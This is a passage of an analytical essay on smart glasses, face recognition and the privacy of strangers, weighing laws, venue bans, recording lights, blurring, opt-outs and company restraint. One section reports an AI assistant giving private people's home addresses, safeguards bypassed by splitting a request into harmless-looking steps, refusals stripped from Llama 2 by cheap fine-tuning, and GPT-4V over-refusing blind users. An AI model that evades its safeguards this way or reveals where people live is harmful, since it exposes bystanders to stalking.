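Australia also made doxxing a federal crime in 2024. Publishing personal details in a menacing or harassing way carries up to six years in prison, or up to seven if the offender targets people for characteristics such as race or religion. Like its American counterparts, the law applies only once someone publishes the details.

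### Is existing law enough?

Technology groups say that existing law is mostly adequate. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, opposed a California bill, arguing that existing laws already deal with unlawful recording. Ambrose (2026) makes a fuller case in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Ambrose argues that all 50 states have laws on recording conversations, many of them from the 1960s, and that critics once raised similar alarms about cameras and later about phone cameras. Ambrose adds that someone who wants to film strangers all day can do it with a phone that has no warning light.

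Alex Ambrose does see one gap, the black market in accessories that block the recording light without triggering Meta's safeguards. Ambrose proposes that governments restrict these accessories as they already restrict radar jammers and the covers some drivers put over number plates to cheat toll cameras. That would be a sensible, narrow law. Ambrose would also like Congress to pass a general privacy law instead of rules for one kind of device.

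The argument is sound for recording. Its examples (wiretap laws, hospital data rules, courtroom bans on filming) all deal with capturing or transmitting information, and none would stop the man from identifying someone he photographed lawfully. If the device makes no difference, as the point about phones suggests, that is a reason to regulate the search, whichever camera took the picture. A federal privacy law would help only if it applied to more than businesses, and the state laws that Congress would probably copy do not.

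Opponents of face recognition have concentrated on the manufacturer. In April 2026, 75 civil-liberties organisations urged Meta to drop its plans to add face recognition to its glasses, warning of stalking and harassment, according to EPIC's *Fortune* (2026). Pressing the manufacturer may be quicker than legislation, but it binds only one company, and the students built I-XRAY without Meta's help.

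A law against identifying strangers would need exceptions for reporters, for victims trying to name an attacker and for people who cannot recognise their friends. An American court would also ask whether it punished people for learning a fact. Regulating the service is probably safer. In 2021 an Illinois judge let the case against Clearview go ahead despite its free-speech defence, accepting that the state could require consent before a company turned people's photographs into face templates. A rule that services may search only the faces of people who have agreed would not punish anyone for wondering who a stranger is, and blind users could still enrol friends who agree.

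Even that rule would cover only faces. If the woman's lanyard had flipped the other way, the man's glasses could have read her name from it, and he could have looked her up with an ordinary web search. The manager trying to unmask the nurse on the hospital forum doesn't need a picture either. The Illinois biometric law expressly excludes writing samples, and no American recording law applies to reading what somebody has posted. In Europe the manager would have less protection than the man on the train, because trying to identify an employee who posts criticism is part of running a workplace, not a household activity.

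## Which rules of conduct and design could protect strangers, and would they hold?

The law mostly allows the man on the train to look the woman up, so her protection depends on his manners and on what companies have built into his glasses, his assistant and the search service. People follow many rules that no court enforces, such as queuing. Such a rule usually lasts only if others can notice a breach, someone who notices is willing to object, and the benefit of breaking it is not too great.

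### What keeps a rule alive

Suppose n people are close enough to notice a breach. Each notices it with probability p, and each person who notices objects with probability q. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them objects is 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ. Let c be what an objection costs the offender, in embarrassment or a spoiled evening, and g what he gains by breaking the rule. The rule deters him when:

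(1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ) × c > g

If somebody takes a loud phone call in a quiet carriage, all forty passengers hear it. If one in twenty would object, the chance of an objection is 87 per cent, so the embarrassment only has to be slightly worse than missing the call to deter the caller. If a man uses smart glasses to look up a woman in the carriage, perhaps one passenger in a thousand would realise. If one in twenty of those would object, the chance of an objection is about 0.2 per cent, and the embarrassment would have to be 500 times worse than giving up the search to deter him.

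The figures are invented, and real passengers don't act independently, because each may hope that someone else will speak up. The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in 1986. His players could gain by breaking a rule, and anyone who saw them could punish them, but doing so left the punisher somewhat worse off. Players tended to leave the punishing to others, and the rule often collapsed. It lasted when players also punished those who let a breach pass.

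### From Google Glass to the club door

Google Glass, the first widely known camera glasses, went to early buyers in 2013 for $1,500. It had a small glowing screen above one eye, which made it easy to tell from ordinary glasses. A Seattle bar announced a ban before customers had received the first pairs. Restaurants turned wearers away and people mocked them as "glassholes" (Cluley, 2026, *Meta's Ray-Bans are being banned from pubs, restaurants, and theatres*). Google's 2014 advice to wearers included asking permission before filming. The rule that cinemas now apply to Meta's glasses dates from the same year (Constantin, 2026, *Meta smart glasses*). Google stopped selling Glass to the public in January 2015.

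It is hard to say how much of that was due to manners. Glass was expensive, looked odd and did little that a phone couldn't. Meta's glasses look like ordinary Ray-Bans, so they are harder to notice and less embarrassing to wear. Shipments of smart glasses in the second quarter of 2026 were 54 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*.

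For a study published in 2014, Tamara Denning and colleagues at the University of Washington took augmented-reality glasses into cafés and interviewed 31 people sitting nearby. Most were indifferent or negative, and some wanted wearers to ask permission before recording. The sample was small, but it points to a problem for any rule that relies on bystanders to object, since people who don't mind being recorded are unlikely to speak up for those who do.

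Some venues now have their staff object to smart glasses instead of leaving it to guests. The New York techno club BASEMENT ejects anyone it finds with smart glasses, even in a bag, and may ban them for life (Houghton, 2026, *More Music Venues Ban Smart Glasses To Protect Fan Privacy*). The Danish venue Radar asks guests to put the glasses away. Burning Man, the desert festival in Nevada, lets people wear them but requires them to get permission from everyone in the frame before recording.

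New York's state courts have made visitors hand over smart glasses at the door since July (Reuters, *Factbox-Countries weigh banning smart glasses over privacy concerns*, 2026). The hacker conference DEF CON banned them even with prescription lenses and told attendees to pack another pair (Ars Technica, *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes*, 2026). Tim Martin, who runs the pub chain Wetherspoons, said the "general code" in pubs was that you don't film customers or staff without permission, and that his instinct was to tell wearers to turn the cameras off (PetaPixel, *UK Venues Ban Meta Smart Glasses En Masse*, 2026).

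The club's ban is the most likely to hold. Staff can find glasses by searching bags, it is their job to object, and a regular banned for life loses more than a video is worth. A pub doesn't search bags, and its bar staff would have to tell Meta's Ray-Bans from ordinary ones while pouring drinks. Norway's government plans to propose a temporary ban on AI glasses in public gathering places, including parks and beaches. That would be harder still to police, because a beach has no entrance where staff could check people.

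Strict bans also exclude people who need smart glasses. The UK Cinema Association said cinema operators recognise that the glasses can help customers with particular access needs, and its members have not adopted a common rule (Reuters' *UK cinemas restricting Meta AI and other smart glasses over piracy concerns* (2026)).

When the cruise company MSC introduced a ban on smart glasses, the analyst Avi Greengart pointed out to Tom's Guide that such a ban does not restrict phones (*This major cruise line just banned Meta Ray-Ban and other smart glasses*). But people notice a phone held up at face height, which is a good reason to treat glasses more strictly.

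### The recording light

In open public places, manufacturers rely on a light to show bystanders that a camera is in use. On the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, a white light blinks while the wearer takes a photo or video, according to Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025). The light is two millimetres across, up from 0.9 millimetres on the earlier Ray-Ban Stories. The camera stops working if something covers the light.

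By June 2026 people were paying $50 to $100 to have the recording light on Ray-Ban Meta glasses destroyed, mostly so that they could film strangers for viral videos (Siddiqui (2026), in *Modders are turning Ray-Ban Meta glasses into spy gear*). In July Meta announced an update that shuts off the camera if the glasses detect a broken light. It also removed advertisements for the service from Facebook Marketplace and threatened legal action against the sellers (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*). In late August a CBS reporter was still able to film with the light covered, so Meta tightened the software again (Maxwell (2026), in *Meta Glasses Users Are Getting Their Cameras Bricked After Tampering With LED*). The software now permanently disables the camera on glasses with a destroyed light.

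Alex Himel, head of wearables at Meta, called this "a little bit of a cat and mouse game" and did not expect it to end. He estimated that owners had tampered with less than 0.1 per cent of all the glasses sold (Capelouto 2026, *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses*). For the seven million pairs sold in 2025, that would be fewer than 7,000. But Meta can count only the tampering it detects, and people who pay for a hidden camera probably film strangers far more than the average wearer does.

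Meta has also made covert filming less rewarding. It removed thousands of posts linked to harassment, pranks and "pickup artists", who film themselves approaching women, and blocked searches for words such as "rizz". This may deter video makers more than the light does, because they film strangers to get an audience. It has less effect on people who post to other companies' sites, and none on those who film only for themselves.

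Even a working light is easy to miss. In 2015 Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues tested whether people noticed a laptop's webcam light. Forty-five per cent noticed it while working on the computer, and 5 per cent while doing a task on paper in front of it. Camera glasses worn by a stranger are further away than a laptop and move about. Their light is also hard to see in daylight and easy to overlook in a crowded club. Blind people cannot see it, and others don't know what it means. Meta has started an advertising campaign to explain it.

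People who do notice the light may not feel able to object. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, told CNN that a person might not feel safe asking a stranger to stop, or might not want to confront their boss.

The light also doesn't show whether the wearer is identifying someone. In its 2025 paper, Meta said that on newer glasses the light stays off when the wearer uses the camera to ask the AI a question, because people would stop noticing a light that blinked all the time. Meta said it would remove key identifying information from the images used for those features. The policy is reasonable when somebody wants a menu translated, but "Who is that?" would also be a question to the AI. If Meta ever allowed that question and kept this policy, the glasses could name the woman with the light off. If the light is on, she learns that the man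 is taking a picture, but not whether he will search for her face later.

Meta is also testing glasses that would listen continuously and take a picture every few seconds, so that wearers could later ask what they had seen or heard, according to a *Financial Times* report that Quiroz-Gutierrez describes. Executives discussed leaving the light off during this recording too, though the plans could change. Meta would not store the raw footage, and the wearer could not open it. But the wearer could still ask who had sat opposite him, if the system had kept that information.

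### Recognition by invitation

Rules built into software don't depend on anyone watching. For example, if smart glasses could recognize only the wearer's contacts, the wearer couldn't use them to look up a stranger.

Contacts-only recognition protects people from strangers, but it does little for a woman whose former partner is looking for her. He already has her name and dozens of photographs, so without a further rule he could save her as a contact and have his glasses alert him whenever she passes.

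A further rule would require people to agree before anyone's glasses could recognise them, for instance by confirming a request on their own phone. They could withdraw their agreement later. An attempt to add someone secretly would then alert that person, who has the most reason to object. The rule would also burden blind users, who would have to ask every colleague, and some colleagues might not feel free to refuse.

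In a 2023 study, Joseph O'Hagan and colleagues surveyed 102 people and found that how much warning and consent respondents wanted from wearers of augmented-reality headsets depended on what the headset was doing and how well they knew the wearer. Manufacturers may resist strict limits on recognition, because the feature is more useful when it covers more people. Meta, for example, considered letting its NameTag recognition feature identify strangers with public Instagram accounts.

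### Blurring

*Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026) sets out Google's plans for its own glasses, which go on sale on 10 December. When a wearer asks Gemini, Google's assistant, about something in view, the glasses are meant to blur bystanders' faces before sending Gemini the picture. Google keeps these pictures out of the user's Gemini history and does not use them to train its AI or target advertisements. Pogorelec notes that the blurring and the detection of tampering are design intentions for now, and advises organisations to test them before allowing the glasses near anything sensitive.

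Most wearers would have no reason to get around face blurring, because they can translate a menu just as well with the waiter's face blurred. Someone who wants a stranger's name can get around it easily. Google blurs faces only in pictures that go to Gemini, so he can save an ordinary photograph and upload it to a search service.

Small failure rates would matter more if glasses took pictures continuously. Suppose the blurring software misses one face in 100 and the glasses take a picture every five seconds. Somebody who sits opposite the wearer for five minutes would appear in 60 pictures, and if the misses were independent, the chance of at least one unblurred picture would be 45 per cent. But the software would probably miss the same face repeatedly at an awkward angle, so some people would be exposed many times and others never. Bystanders could not tell whether their faces had been blurred,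 so independent testing matters.

### Opting out

People can ask PimEyes to leave their faces out of its results, but they must upload a clear picture of themselves, and preferably several from different angles, according to Dublin Inquirer's *As government moves to give Gardaí facial-recognition tech, it's already available*. Subscribers who pay at least €40 a month can also hide pictures manually. Allyn reports that the opt-out did not always work in tests.

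Opting out of one face search service does not remove a person from the others. Someone who wanted to be removed from all nine services that Silverman questioned would have to send a photo of her face to each, including the one in Iran. People who have never heard of face search would not opt out at all.

PimEyes also has a rule that people may search only for themselves or for someone who has agreed. Outsiders cannot see when someone breaks it. The company sees each search but not who is making it, and it would lose subscribers if it refused their searches. It also publishes praise from news organisations that use the service for investigations, which is hard to reconcile with the rule. When the Dublin Inquirer repeatedly tested the company's ban on searching for children, the site blocked searches for younger children but allowed them for teenagers. PimEyes does block access from 27 countries,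 including Russia, Iran and China, in case governments use it against protesters, so it can enforce some limits when it chooses.

A service could enforce the self-search rule by taking a live picture of the customer and returning only matches to that face. Someone determined might fool the check with a convincing fake, but people who were merely curious would seldom go that far. The check would also block searches to identify war criminals or to find out whether a date has a history of violence, unless the service handled those separately.

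A milder rule could follow American credit reporting, where agencies must tell people, on request, who has recently obtained their file. If face-search services kept a similar list, the woman could find out who had looked her up, and a former partner would have to consider that she might. She would first have to prove that the face was hers, and the service would have to verify its customers' names. Reporters and crime victims would need a delay or an exemption, or their searches would warn the people they were investigating.

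### Detectors and disguises

Some bystanders have bought an app that warns them when smart glasses are nearby. AntiZuck Smart Glasses Scanner, a $2.99 iPhone app, reached third place among paid apps in the American App Store (Digital Trends' *Meta accused of preparing facial recognition features for AI smart glasses*). It detects the Bluetooth signals of several brands, including Amazon's Echo Frames, which have no camera, so a warning does not always mean that a camera is nearby.

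The alert shows that somebody nearby has smart glasses, but not who it is or whether they are recording. If one passenger in fifty wore a pair, the app would go off in about half of all full carriages, and its user would probably learn to ignore it. Google has considered building similar alerts, but Juston Payne, a product director there, told CNN that they could leave people feeling less in control, wondering "What am I meant to do now?" Google is also studying whether to limit the camera in certain places, but wearers could get around this by putting their phone in airplane mode.

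Other people try to defeat the recognition software. In 2016 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University printed patterned spectacle frames that made a face-recognition program fail to recognise the wearer or mistake them for someone else. They designed the patterns using knowledge of how the program worked, which a passenger does not have. In 2020 a team at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, which makes tiny changes to photographs before people post them, so that programs trained on those pictures fail to recognise the person later.

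Evani Radiya-Dixit, Florian Tramèr and colleagues explained in 2021 why such protection does not last. People cannot change the copies others hold of pictures they have already posted, and a company can search those copies again once it has better software. Any disguise that leaves a usable photograph has the same weakness, because later software may still identify the wearer. A disguise also has to defeat every program that might search the picture, and it may attract stares.

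### Assistants that refuse

The main AI developers have told their assistants not to name strangers. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4V, a model that could interpret images, refused to identify people in photographs more than 98 per cent of the time, according to its 2023 system card. The photographs included celebrities, members of Congress and OpenAI employees. Anthropic told developers in its documentation that they could not use Claude to name people in images and that Claude would refuse to do so. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, told them not to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online. Google's rules for its AI services prohibit tracking or monitoring people without their consent.

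Refusing can also hurt users. In 2023, GPT-4V stopped describing faces to some blind people who used it through the app Be My Eyes, because OpenAI was worried that it could identify people. These users lost information that sighted people get by looking.

Not every developer was as strict. In December 2025 the news site Futurism gave Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, the names of 33 people who were not public figures and asked for their addresses. Grok gave correct current home addresses for ten of them, outdated home addresses for seven and work addresses for four. Other leading chatbots refused similar requests. The test was small, and the addresses probably came from public pages, but the difficulty of finding and combining such pages, known as practical obscurity, used to prevent people from getting them in one answer.

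An assistant's refusal also depends on what the user appears to be asking for. Li, who matched Anthropic's interviews to published work, reported that the safeguards failed when a searcher split the task into steps that looked harmless. In I-XRAY, PimEyes matched the faces and the language model only had to read web pages, so a model that refused to recognise faces would not have stopped the identification. Rules about faces don't cover identification from writing, such as when Claude recognised Kelsey Piper's prose.

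A developer can at least see what people ask its assistant, which is how ChatGPT flagged the Florida stalker. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where nobody else sees the requests. Users can also train such a model to stop refusing requests. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most refusals from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. People have since shared modified models that anyone can download, so users don't have to do the training themselves.

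Refusals are most useful against people acting on impulse, because a man whose assistant refuses him on the train may not bother to find another tool before his stop. This matters because many searches are probably made out of mere curiosity. But a stalker willing to spend an evening on the search would get round the refusals.

### Companies that hold back

Large companies have also restrained themselves. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said in 2011 that Google had built face search but decided not to release it because it would be too dangerous in the wrong hands. Google refused to approve face-recognition apps for Glass in 2013. Its app store now bans apps that use the new glasses' camera for real-time facial identification. Shahram Izadi, who leads Google's work on such devices, told CNN that the company had no plans to add face recognition to the glasses "now or in the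 future". Facebook deleted more than a billion face templates when it shut down its photo-tagging system in 2021. Meta has been less definite about its glasses. Himel told Semafor in September 2026 that face recognition was "not something we're looking to do right now".

A company's decisions are easier to police than a passenger's. A company cannot secretly sell a feature to millions of people, and *WIRED* found Meta's system before it launched. Campaigners, journalists and regulators are ready to object. The difficulty is that a company could make money by offering a feature its competitors withhold.

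Technology analysts told Allyn in 2023 that large companies would probably have to offer face search eventually to stay competitive. They pointed to chatbots, which the big companies had kept in their laboratories until OpenAI released ChatGPT. But by December 2026, nine years after PimEyes began, neither Google nor Meta had released a public face search. This may be partly because they have more to lose than a company of 12 people, as Facebook's $650 million settlement in Illinois showed.

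The argument is stronger for glasses. If Meta added recognition and buyers liked it, Google would lose sales by refusing, and each company would have an excuse to follow the other. A shared rule would remove that excuse because neither would lose customers to the other by obeying it, but the rule would not bind smaller makers.

### Three pairs of glasses in a café

The woman from the train stops at a café with 30 customers, three of whom wear glasses that can look up any face on the open web. The table shows what the other customers would notice under each rule if the café or the companies adopted it alone.

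| Rule | What the others can see | What a wearer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Three people in ordinary-looking glasses | Look up anyone |
| The café bans camera glasses | A notice, and staff asking people to take them off | Take a picture with a phone and search later |
| A recording light | A blink when someone saves a picture, if they are watching | Use AI features that leave the light off, or search a saved picture |
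| Recognition only of people who agree | Nothing, unless a wearer asks them to enrol | See the names of those who agreed |
| Blurring before the AI sees the picture | Nothing | Save a picture and upload it elsewhere |
| Opting out of a search service | Nothing | Search everyone else, or use another service |
| A detector app | An alert, with no sign of whose glasses caused it | Look up anyone |
| Assistants that refuse | Nothing | Use a tool that doesn't refuse |

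The ban gives the woman the most to act on, because she can ask the owner to deal with the man. The light gives her a chance to object, turn her back or leave. The detector app may give her a reason to leave, but she would be giving up her coffee because of three people who may only be listening to music. The other rules give her nothing to object to, so they protect her only if they work without her help.

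For smart glasses, recognition by invitation would protect strangers best, because the glasses would identify only people who had agreed to it. A man wearing them could learn the names of his friends and nobody else, unless he used another device such as his phone. If face-search services also required a live picture of the customer and searched only for that face, his phone would not help him either. He would have to find a service that ignored the rule, and the harder that was, the fewer people would try.

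The café's ban would work better on regulars than on one-time visitors. If busy staff notice a pair of glasses on only one visit in ten, a tourist who comes once has a 10 per cent chance of having to take them off. A regular who comes 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of having to do so at least once, in front of people he will see again next week. On the train, he would also be among familiar faces, but it would be nobody's job to notice the glasses.
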